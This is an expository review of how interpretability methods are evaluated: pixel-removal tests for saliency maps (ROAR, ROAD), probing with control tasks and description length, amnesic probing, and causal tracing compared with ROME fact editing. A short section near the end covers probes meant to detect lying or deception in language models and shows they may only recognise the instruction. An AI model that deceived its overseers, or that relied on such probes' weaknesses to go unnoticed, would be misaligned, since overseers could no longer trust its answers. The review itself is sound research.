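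| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, using gradients | 11.09 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad, using gradients | 10.41 | 9.23 |

The gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop all did worse than random removal. The paper reports this for every level of removal, but in its detailed results Guided Backprop slightly beat random on all three collections at 10% removal. Ordinary SmoothGrad didn't help. On Birdsnap, accuracy was still 65.02% after removing the 90% of pixels ranked most important by SmoothGrad applied to gradients, almost as high as with whole images.

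SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Like SmoothGrad, both compute maps *g*ₙ for several noisy copies of the image (15 in these experiments), but instead of simply averaging the maps they use:

- SmoothGrad-Squared: mean of *g*ₙ²
- VarGrad: mean of *g*ₙ² − (mean of *g*ₙ)²

The two are nearly the same when the average map is close to zero, as Hooker and colleagues found it was for many images. They couldn't explain why these methods worked so well, but noticed that both seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels.

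The three basic methods did poorly partly because the researchers ranked pixels from the most positive score to the most negative. The 10% left at the end therefore had the most negative scores, but a strongly negative score also indicates a strong effect. On Birdsnap, models retrained on only the bottom tenth of the integrated gradients ranking reached 60.30% accuracy, compared with 62.64% for the top tenth and about 38% for a random tenth. Both ends of the ranking apparently held useful pixels. When the researchers squared the scores, so that only their size counted, the basic methods did slightly better than random.

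Dropping the sign makes integrated gradients look better in the pixel-deletion test, although it made the method look worse in the weight-randomization test. A map's score can therefore depend on the easily overlooked choice of whether to keep the signs, and the "no better than random" result applies only to signed maps.

### What retraining changes

ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained classifier rather than the one being explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this, and argued that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original classifier as well. If accuracy stays high, that is weaker evidence that the original classifier didn't use those pixels. Suppose a classifier recognizes a bird by its beak, although the feet would work just as well. A correct map highlights the beak, but after the beak is removed, a new classifier can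 learn to use the feet. Accuracy stays high, so the map gets a bad score.

Photographs often contain this kind of redundancy because neighbouring pixels are similar. Hooker and colleagues therefore measured accuracy at several levels of removal. A sudden drop might show the level at which the last copy of some information disappeared. These measurements can reveal redundancy, but they can't show which copy the original classifier used.

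Retraining also lets the new classifier learn from which pixels were erased. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that reports whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map highlights the object, so ROAR erases it. But the erased patch is on the same side as the object was, so the new classifier can still get the answer from the patch's position. Because accuracy doesn't fall, ROAR gives the good map a bad score.

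They express this in terms of mutual information, *I*, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reveals about another. Let *C* be the class, *M* the mask marking which pixels are missing, and *x*′ the image after filling in those pixels. Then

*I*(*x*′; *C*) = *I*(*C*; *x*′ | *M*) + *I*(*C*; *M*) − *I*(*C*; *M* | *x*′).

The left side determines how accurate the retrained classifier can be. The first term on the right is the information in the surviving pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The third is the information the mask would add beyond what is already in the filled image. If the filled pixels are easy to spot, the mask can be fully recovered from the image, so the third term is zero and all the information in the mask's shape counts towards the result.

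This leak can be large. Rong and colleagues trained a classifier on the masks alone for the small photographs of CIFAR-10. With masks from SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a classifier trained on the full images. A small network could also identify, almost without error, which pixels had been filled with the average colour. Leakage may therefore be another reason the basic methods did worse than random removal, since a random mask contains no information about the class.

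### Filling the holes less visibly

Rong and colleagues proposed ROAD (Remove and Debias), which fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The weights are 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. If a neighbour is also missing, its value becomes another unknown, and ROAD solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. Adding a little random noise makes the filled pixels harder to recognize.

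They judged the new filling by whether two tests that should agree did agree. One test removes the most important pixels first, and accuracy should fall quickly if the map is good. The other removes the least important first, and accuracy should stay high. Each test ranked eight methods. With the average colour as the filling, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with retraining and 0.01 without. With the new filling, the correlations rose to 0.61 and 0.58.

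Retraining also changed the rankings much less. The rankings with and without it had a correlation of 0.84 for most-important-first removal and 0.94 for least-important-first, up from 0.15 and 0.09. ROAD therefore leaves out retraining, which cuts the time to evaluate one method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds. Leaving it out also means the test uses the classifier the maps are supposed to explain, rather than a new one that could learn to classify images from the mask.

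The new filling changed which methods performed best. Among the four variants of integrated gradients on CIFAR-10, SmoothGrad came first and VarGrad last, whether the researchers removed the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked pixels first. Hooker and colleagues had found nearly the opposite on their three larger datasets. The reversal wasn't general, since SmoothGrad-Squared was still among the best methods when applied to Guided Backprop.

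ROAD's consistency also did not extend to larger photographs. On Food-101, the new filling raised the correlation between the two removal orders from −0.26 to 0.26 with retraining, but lowered it from 0.32 to −0.03 without retraining, which is how ROAD works. Rong and colleagues point out that the methods' curves were very close together on this dataset, so small differences could change the ranking. They also argue that perfect agreement may not be desirable, since a method might be good at finding irrelevant pixels but poor at finding important ones. Still, agreement between the two orders was the main evidence for the new filling, and ROAD did not show it on Food-101.

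### Blurred maps score better

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) found an early sign of another problem when they introduced a new saliency method in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*. GradCAM and one other method slightly outperformed theirs under ROAR. They suspected this was because the rival maps were smoother, and when they smoothed their own maps, the difference disappeared.

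Song, Cha and Seo (2026) examined this systematically in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They started from the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal without further access to its source can't add information about that source. Blurring a saliency map without looking at the network therefore can't add information about the network. If blurring improves the ROAR score, then a better score is not in itself evidence of a more informative map.

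Their proof that this can happen uses two features, *X*₁ and *X*₂, which are independent coin flips with values 0 and 1. The label is *X*₁. A third coin flip, *Z*, determines which feature the saliency map ranks higher. If *Z* = 1, the map is (2, 1) and ROAR removes *X*₁. If *Z* = 2, the map is (1, 2) and ROAR removes *X*₂, which leaves the label in the input. When zeros replace the removed features, the best retrained classifier is right 75% of the time.

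If we replace both scores with their sum, which is always 3, and subtract a tiny amount *ε* from the second, every map becomes (3, 3 − *ε*). This map is the same whatever *Z* is, so it contains no information about the model. But ROAR now always removes *X*₁, so the retrained classifier can only guess. Its accuracy falls to 50%, which counts as an improvement in the map under ROAR.

The example depends on a lucky choice of which score to reduce. Subtracting the tiny amount from the first score instead would make ROAR always remove *X*₂, and accuracy would rise to 100%. The example proves that a map can lose all its information about the model and still get a better score, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

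Song and colleagues blurred maps on CIFAR-10, the house-number photographs of SVHN and the bird photographs of CUB-200. They tested nine kinds of map, including some controls, at three levels of removal, making 81 comparisons in all. A mild Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of them and the ROAD score in 78. Replacing each value in a map with the highest one nearby, which also makes the map less speckled, improved the ROAR score in 74 and the ROAD score in 76. These counts show only the direction of each change, and some changes were small. GradCAM was the main exception, probably because its maps are already coarse.

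A comparison between two kinds of random removal on CUB-200 gives a clearer result. One erased randomly chosen pixels, and the other erased a single rectangle of the same total area in a random position. Neither used any information about the network. The retrained accuracies, in percent, were:

| Share of the image removed | Random pixels | Random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6 | 65.9 |
| 30% | 72.7 | 43.8 |
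| 50% | 71.0 | 28.2 |
| 70% | 67.7 | 17.1 |
| 90% | 62.0 | 5.3 |

Scattered holes remove little information because the surrounding pixels contain much of what was deleted, whereas a large rectangle can remove a whole head or wing. ROAD's filling probably doesn't correct for this difference, because averaging the neighbours can restore an isolated pixel quite well but not the middle of a large hole.

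Mask smoothness also predicted much of the difference in retrained accuracy between saliency methods. Song and colleagues measured each mask's *total variation*, which is low when the removed pixels form compact patches. A straight-line fit on total variation accounted for 82% to 95% of the differences in accuracy, depending on the dataset and the amount removed.

This correlation doesn't prove that smoothness is all that matters. Objects are compact, so a method that correctly finds the object a classifier relies on will also produce a compact mask. A blurred map may also be a better explanation, despite the data processing inequality, because averaging a noisy measurement with its neighbours adds no information but often brings the measurement closer to the truth. The random rectangle is stronger evidence because neither explanation applies to it. Song and colleagues don't recommend abandoning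 ROAR or ROAD, but they advise reporting total variation alongside the scores.

### The replacement value can decide the winner

Many researchers still use deletion and insertion tests without retraining because they take little compute. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested how much the results depend on what replaces the deleted pixels. They compared more than 15 saliency methods on ImageNet using 11 replacements, including black, the average colour, several kinds of noise and shuffled pixels. The methods' ranking under the deletion test changed so much with the replacement that someone could choose a replacement to favour a particular method.

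They proved that this happens even in a linear model, where the score is Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ plus a constant. Suppose two pixels have values 1 and 5 and weights 3 and 1. Setting the first to zero lowers the score by 3, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 5, so the second matters more. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives the same order, and they proved that this method, integrated gradients and RISE are all optimal when pixels are set to zero. If a researcher instead adds the same random amount to either pixel, the score changes three times as much for the first. The change no longer depends on the pixel's original value, and they proved that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal in this case.

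Both rankings are valid, because one replacement tests the effect of turning a pixel black and the other tests the effect of changing it by a certain amount. Hama and colleagues make a similar point about the starting image for insertion. A classification may depend on many pixels when the comparison is with a blurred background, but on only a few when it is with an image that an adversary has altered just enough to fool the classifier.

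The insertion test gave much more stable rankings in Picard and colleagues' experiments, but apparently for a bad reason. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images whose activations in the network were far from those of the images it normally processes. Methods scored well if they quickly made the image recognizable again. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), which introduced another saliency method, likewise found that insertion favours spread-out maps, while deletion favours sharp ones. The paper prefers deletion because that test starts from the real image.

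A good replacement would remove information without making the image strange, and none of the 11 did both well. Filling the hole with realistic content from a generative model fails because it can restore the information that was deleted. If a classifier recognizes huskies by the snow behind them, the generative model is likely to replace the deleted snow with more snow. Picard and colleagues instead computed a replacement image for each network, chosen to bring the activations just before the output layer as close to zero as possible. This balanced the two goals better than the others did, but the image differs from network to network, and the search may not find the best one.

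### Which of the 2018 conclusions still stand

The finding that a classifier can fail on a damaged image that has lost little information still holds, because it comes from removing pixels at random and doesn't depend on saliency maps or ROAR's ranking of them. Hooker and colleagues concluded from it that retraining was necessary. That is now less clear, because with ROAD's filling, the rankings with and without retraining were similar on both CIFAR-10 and Food-101.

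Later work has narrowed the claim that gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop are no better than random. It applies to signed maps when the deleted pixels are filled with the average colour, and even the original experiments found a slight advantage over random once the scores were squared. Because of redundancy and leakage, the result also can't show that these maps misdescribe the original classifier, although they may. Guided Backprop's insensitivity to the class is better evidence that its maps do.

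SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad produced large falls in accuracy on all three datasets, but these falls don't support the claim that the methods give a more accurate account of the classifier, because deleting a random rectangle can also produce a large fall. Removing 90% of the pixels, as ranked by VarGrad applied to Guided Backprop, left accuracy at 5.2% on Birdsnap, almost the same as the 5.3% left by the random rectangle on CUB-200.

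VarGrad may still do more than produce compact holes. Removing the 10% of pixels it ranked highest lowered accuracy on Birdsnap by about 21 points more than removing random pixels did, while removing a rectangle on CUB-200 lowered it by about 10 points more. The datasets and training differed, so this comparison is only suggestive. Even if it holds up, VarGrad might only be locating the bird, and erasing the bird would lower accuracy whether or not the original classifier relied on it. Hooker and colleagues compared VarGrad with scattered pixels and an edge detector. A fairer control would be a random mask with holes of the same size and compactness, like the size-matched perturbations that Kousar and Zia used for ablation.

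## Probes that scored well on random labels

ROAR judges a saliency map by training a new classifier, which may reach the answer differently from the original model. Probes are also trained classifiers and carry the same risk. If a probe can predict a property from a model's activations, researchers usually conclude that the model represents that property. By 2019 they had drawn this conclusion about verb tense, sentence structure and parts of speech, often from accuracies well above 90%.

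In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained the same kinds of probe to predict real grammatical labels and random ones. Some scored almost as well on the random labels. Later experiments tested whether models use the information that probes find.

### How a probe can learn the task by itself

To probe for parts of speech, a researcher runs sentences through a trained model, keeps its weights fixed, and records the list of numbers **h** that one layer produces for each word. Human annotators have already marked each word's part of speech. The researcher trains the probe on these pairs and tests it on new sentences. The simplest choice is a linear probe:

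probabilities of the labels = softmax(*A***h** + *b*),

where training sets *A* and *b*, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. An MLP probe puts one or more hidden layers in between, often with hundreds of units, so it can learn much more complicated rules.

Suppose a layer did nothing except give each word its own arbitrary code. A powerful probe could learn which part of speech goes with each code. It would score well because most English words are usually used as one part of speech, but the layer would supply only the word's identity, and the probe would have learned the parts of speech in training.

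### Building a control task

Hewitt and Liang's control task measures how much a probe can memorize in this way. It gives each distinct word a random label, drawn with the same frequencies as the real ones, and the word keeps that label wherever it appears. For the sentence "We fish where fish swim", the labels might be:

| Word | Part of speech | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| We | pronoun | noun |
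| fish | verb | preposition |
| where | adverb | verb |
| fish | noun | preposition |
| swim | verb | noun |

The real task requires context because "fish" can be a verb or a noun. In the control task, each word has one random label regardless of context, so a probe can learn that "fish" is labeled a preposition only by seeing the word in training and memorizing its label. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

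Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model from 2018 that starts with a fixed vector for each word and then adds context in two further layers. They used about 40,000 training sentences with 45 possible tags. These are the results for layer 1, in percent:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
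| The same MLP with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on real grammatical labels and by 21.6 points on random labels, though the linear probe also memorized a good deal. The MLP's 97.3% accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about ELMo, because a probe that memorizes so well might have needed little from the model beyond the identity of each word.

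Dropout, which randomly switches off some of a probe's inputs and hidden units during training, was the most popular way to limit a powerful probe. It made the MLP slightly less selective but raised the linear probe's selectivity to 29.8. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units worked much better and barely lowered accuracy on the real task.

On a second task, predicting which other word each word depends on grammatically, an MLP scored 92.3% on the real labels and 93.0% on the random ones. ELMo may still encode syntax despite this result. The random version assigned each word one of only three rules (point to itself, to the first word or to the last), which is easier to memorize than 45 tags. The MLP also beat the simplest probe by 3.3 points on the real task, and Hewitt and Liang accept that a simple probe may be unable to extract some syntactic information.

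### Which layer is better at parts of speech?

Several earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's layer 1 than from layer 2. Hewitt and Liang confirmed this, but found that selectivity was higher for layer 2. They also tested a null model, in which an untrained network added context to ELMo's word vectors.

| Source of activations | Linear accuracy | Linear selectivity | MLP accuracy | MLP selectivity |
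|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| Layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| Layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

The MLP probe is no more accurate on layer 2 than on an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to recover from the untrained network and from layer 1, so probes there can rely on a memorized dictionary. Probes on layer 2 have to rely more on something else, possibly the part of speech itself.

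This leaves no support for the claim that layer 1 represents parts of speech better than layer 2, but it doesn't show that layer 2 represents them better. Selectivity rises as control accuracy falls, so layer 2 could score higher simply because it retains less information about word identity. The paper describes the reversal as consistent across all probes and both tasks, but its simplest probe for grammatical dependencies was more accurate on layer 1 (89.7% against 84.5%) and slightly more selective there (6.7 against 6.2).

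### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between a word's tag *T* and its activations *R*:

*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*) ≥ *H*(*T*) − *H*_q(*T* | *R*).

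Here *H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the tag before the activations are known, *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains afterward, and *H*_q is the probe's cross-entropy, an error measure that can't be smaller than *H*(*T* | *R*). A probe therefore can't overestimate the information, and the best probe gives the closest estimate. On this view, the choice between a representation that encodes the structure and a probe that has learned the task is a "false dichotomy".

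They also objected to the control task because it forces an ambiguous word like "love" to have a single label, so the ideal solution is a lookup table, which is nothing like language. They saw no reason to penalize memorization, since learning words is part of knowing a language.

Pimentel and colleagues prove that, under their definition, activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the raw text if every sentence produces different activations, since the sentence can then in principle be recovered from them. A perfect probe would therefore reveal only something about English, not about the model. They conclude that future work should study how *easily* information can be extracted, but they did not try to define ease.

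Their experiments compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, in 11 languages. In theory, BERT's activations contain at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText's vectors, because they also identify the word. But in six languages they measured as containing less, even after the best of 50 probes was chosen for each estimate. The probes were evidently imperfect enough that the result depended partly on how easy the information was to extract.

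*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2020) defends the original distinction by showing that it is valid in information-theoretic terms. It also shows that the two teams' criteria for choosing probes have the same errors, apart from irrelevant terms, and largely agree in practice. *Pareto Probing* (2020) takes a middle position and treats accuracy and simplicity as goals to trade off against each other.

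### Counting the bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, found a way to measure ease of extraction. Suppose Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. In the simpler of their two methods, she proceeds as follows:

1. She sends the first 0.1% of the labels without any compression.
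2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. She uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block, which costs few bits if the predictions are good.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 with larger and larger blocks until Bob has everything.

The total cost, or *description length*, is

*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ(block *i* + 1),

where *t*₁ is the size of the first block, *K* is the number of possible labels, and *p*ᵢ(block *i* + 1) is the probability that the probe trained on the first *i* blocks gives to the correct labels in the next one. If a simple rule connects the activations to the labels, the probe finds it early and the rest is cheap. Random labels stay expensive because the probe can't predict the label of a word it hasn't seen.

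Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with an MLP that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units, and they included layer 0, the fixed word vectors. Without compression, the labels would take a little over 5,000 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, parts of speech | Accuracy, random labels | Kilobits, parts of speech | Kilobits, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
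| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real ones, because each word's fixed vector identifies the word but not, for example, whether "fish" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. The random labels still took far more bits to encode. Across ten probe designs, the layer 0 comparison was misleading in eight when measured by accuracy and in none when measured by description length.

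Description length, like accuracy but unlike selectivity, favours layer 1 over layer 2 for parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang's explanation could still be right, since random labels also took fewer bits on layer 1, which is consistent with word identity being easier to recover there. Accuracy can hardly settle the question, because Voita and Titov found that changing the random seed could reverse the order of the two layers.

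Description length also separates trained networks from untrained ones more clearly. When the researchers randomized ELMo's weights above layer 0, accuracy on parts of speech from layer 1 fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, while the description length rose from 192 to 294 kilobits. (These figures come from a different dataset.)

### When two controls disagree

Selectivity assumes that accuracy on random labels reflects the probe alone. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case where this assumption fails. Instead of attaching a separate classifier to the language model GPT-2, they had GPT-2 predict the label itself. They put a trainable prefix of 200 artificial tokens before the sentence and adjusted only that prefix. They then compared this method with ordinary probes, using both random labels and an untrained GPT-2 as controls (all figures in percent):

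| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity | Parts of speech, untrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 |
| MLP | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 |
| Linear | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 |

Prompting ranks worst of the three on selectivity but best on the untrained-network test, where it barely beats the 12.6% accuracy that comes from always guessing the most common tag. To find out why the rankings differ, Li and colleagues trained all three on random labels with the untrained GPT-2. Accuracy fell for all three, and for prompting it fell from 74.5% to 7.7%. Performance on random labels therefore depends on the model's activations as well as on the probe.

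The paper gives more weight to the untrained-network test than to the random-label test, and concludes that prompting learns little by itself. That conclusion is doubtful, because the prefix works through the network's own layers and may fail on an untrained network only because those layers are useless to it. With the trained GPT-2, the prefix memorized three-quarters of the random labels.

### Information the model has no use for

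A model may not use a property even when a probe passes all these checks and the property really is in the activations. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this by making a property useless for the training task, which was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one version of the training data, they kept only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer.

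A probe could nevertheless read tense from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of mixed data and 50% for guessing. The probe can't have done this by memorizing verbs, because the words that carried the tense in the test sentences did not appear in its training data.

Much but not all of the information came from the word vectors the networks started with, which came from earlier training on other text. When a network trained on the full data started from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Ravichander and colleagues also trained networks to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" had no bearing on the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this information.

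### Erasing a property

A more direct test is to remove the property from the activations and see whether the model gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They trained a linear probe, removed the activation directions it relied on, and repeated this on what was left until a new probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered activations to BERT's final word-prediction step.

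As a control, they also removed the same number of random directions. Kousar and Zia later used a similar control for ablation. Before any directions were removed, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. Its accuracy was this high because the words were visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
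|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions, so the model clearly uses it. A probe detected the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for guessing, but removing that information did no harm. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance to the model, although six properties are too few to say much about a correlation.

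The result for grammatical dependencies is weaker than it looks. BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, so removing 738 of them destroys almost all the information they hold, and removing 738 random dimensions hurt accuracy nearly as much. In a second experiment, the researchers hid the words BERT had to predict, as in its original training, and accuracy was 4.67% whether they removed the dependency information or random dimensions. By the paper's own rule, that is no evidence that BERT uses grammatical dependencies.

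Hiding the words also narrows the claim about phrases. Removing information about phrase starts now lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing information about phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%. Removing random directions lowered it only to 57.5% and 57.3%, respectively. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries slightly when it has to guess a word, and may use them more in earlier layers, which these experiments did not alter.

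The method also misses anything a linear probe can't find, and it removes information correlated with the property. To check for the second problem, the researchers gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its output step. With the 12-tag version of parts of speech, accuracy returned to 97.3%, about what the unaltered activations reached with similar retraining. With dependencies, accuracy reached only 73.8%, so the method had removed other information too.

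### Fitting the control to the shortcut

Control tasks are still used, but they work only if they test for the shortcut a probe might use. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) trained probes to predict whether two countries share a border, and shuffled the answers as a control. Accuracy was 81% to 87% on the real task and about 50% on the shuffled one. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because a probe can't transfer memorized random answers to new pairs of countries, so the control was bound to score about 50%. The comparison with Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, was more informative. Word2Vec scored 85%, so the newer models had little or no advantage.

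Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, built a control much closer to the original, assigning random tags to words in six languages. Selectivity for parts of speech was positive in every layer of all seven models, except in Igbo, a language with little training data. So the claim that these models encode parts of speech holds less generally than the high raw accuracies suggested. For classifying whole news articles, which have no single word to label at random, they compared the models with an untrained network instead.

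In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (November 2026), Mehrafarin and Konstas designed their controls around position in a text. They studied the reasoning that LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B write out before answering a question. At each token of that reasoning, they copied the model's activations into another run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the activations "recovering" if that answer was correct and "failed" if it was not. They trained a linear probe to predict this label for each of 25 tasks.

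Early positions in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained two kinds of control probe. The first used random labels, with all activations at the same position sharing a label, so a probe could learn the labels only by detecting position. The second used the real labels, shuffled among activations at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but removes any other link between activations and labels.

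They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random recovering example above a random failed one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Real labels | One random label per position | Labels shuffled within positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

All 50 probes beat the shuffled control, and 49 beat the other control. The exception was Qwen on causal judgement questions, where the real probe scored only 0.524. Position therefore explains part of the probes' success but not most of it. Mehrafarin and Konstas also found that a probe's weights can be a poor guide to what it detects. The weights pointed in a very different direction from the average difference between recovering and failed activations, because a classifier also uses its weights to cancel noise.

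### Probes for lies and deception

Researchers now train probes to detect when a language model is lying, and here the likely shortcut is harder to identify. A deceptive answer usually follows a particular kind of instruction and often contains a false statement, so a probe might detect the instruction or the falsehood instead of the deception. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes on a dataset of personas that contradict the facts, and noted that some so-called deception probes were effectively trained to detect lies. Lying and deception differ because a person can deceive someone with a true but misleading statement.

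*Caught in the Act* (2025) tried to rule out such correlated features in its deception probes by repeatedly removing directions, as in amnesic probing, and counting how many could predict deception. The count alone can't rule them out, because it includes every direction that predicts the label, even those that do so only through the wording of the instruction.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes that learn to distinguish an instruction to be honest from an instruction to deceive. As a control, it inserted replies that stated no answer, so there was no difference in lying for a probe to detect. The probes could still tell the two instructions apart. They also failed to rank actual lies consistently when the model gave its own replies in a game. Their high scores may reflect only recognition of the instruction, so the scores don't support the claim that the probes detect lying.

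## Causal tracing that did not predict where to edit a fact

Causal tracing, a form of activation patching, avoids the main weakness of probes because it changes the activations and measures the effect on the output. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used it to argue that language models recall facts in the MLP blocks of their middle layers, and that those blocks are therefore the place to edit a fact. Their editing method worked well, which seemed to confirm both claims.

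*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared causal tracing results with editing results for individual facts. The tracing result for a fact gave almost no information about which layer to edit.

### Tracing one fact

Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", which a model should complete with "Seattle". Causal tracing runs the model three times:

1. The clean run processes the prompt normally and saves the activations.
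2. The corrupted run adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so the model can no longer tell what the prompt is about and will probably answer wrongly.
3. The restored run uses the same noise, but copies in a clean activation at one layer and one token, then lets the model finish.

The tracing effect is the rise in the probability of the right answer:

tracing effect = P(Seattle | noisy subject, clean activation restored) − P(Seattle | noisy subject).

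When Hase and colleagues traced this prompt, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 with noise. If restoring some activation raised it to 0.462, the tracing effect would be 0.461, half of the probability that the noise had removed.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. Adding noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the activations at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 percentage points. They then restored only the outputs of MLP blocks, ten neighbouring layers at a time, because restoring a single block had a negligible effect. This recovered up to 6.6 points at the same token, compared with 1.6 for attention.

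"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" proposed that the middle MLP blocks retrieve the subject's properties while the model processes the last token of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. This pattern holds on average, but some facts don't fit it. For a prompt about who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows" rather than the last token of the name.

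### Rewriting one fact

The editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats part of an MLP block as a lookup table. The block multiplies its input by two weight matrices in turn. The first step produces a pattern of activations that identifies the subject, called the *key*. The second matrix, *W*, turns the key into the block's output, the *value*. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME does the following:

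1. It computes the key for "Space Needle", averaged over short random openings to the sentence. Call this *k*\*.
2. It searches for a value *v*\* that would make the model answer "Paris" if the block produced it, without changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a".
3. It changes *W* so that *k*\* now produces *v*\*.

The new matrix is

*Ŵ* = *W* + *Λ*(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ, where *Λ* = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*).

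Here *C* summarizes the keys that ordinary text produces. Multiplying *Ŵ* by *k*\* cancels the denominator and leaves *v*\*. For any other key, the output moves along *Λ* by an amount that depends on how much that key overlaps with *C*⁻¹*k*\*, so most unrelated facts should barely change.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-2 XL with 7,500 false statements from CounterFact, a dataset they built to test such edits. After an edit, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one in 100.0% of cases, and in 96.4% when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the model gave the true answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing.

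"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" also tested ROME at different layers and tokens. Edits carried over best to reworded prompts when made at the last token of the subject and around layer 18, close to where the tracing effects peaked. The paper took this as evidence of where and how the model stores facts. But it conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. If that is right, a successful edit at layer 18 can't show that the original fact was stored there.

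### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

Hase and colleagues used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers. They took a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, so that there was something to locate. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at each layer, restoring five neighbouring MLP blocks at a time, as a fraction of the probability that the noise had removed. They then edited the same fact with ROME at nine different layers and computed a rewrite score:

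rewrite score = (*p*_after − *p*_before) / (1 − *p*_before),

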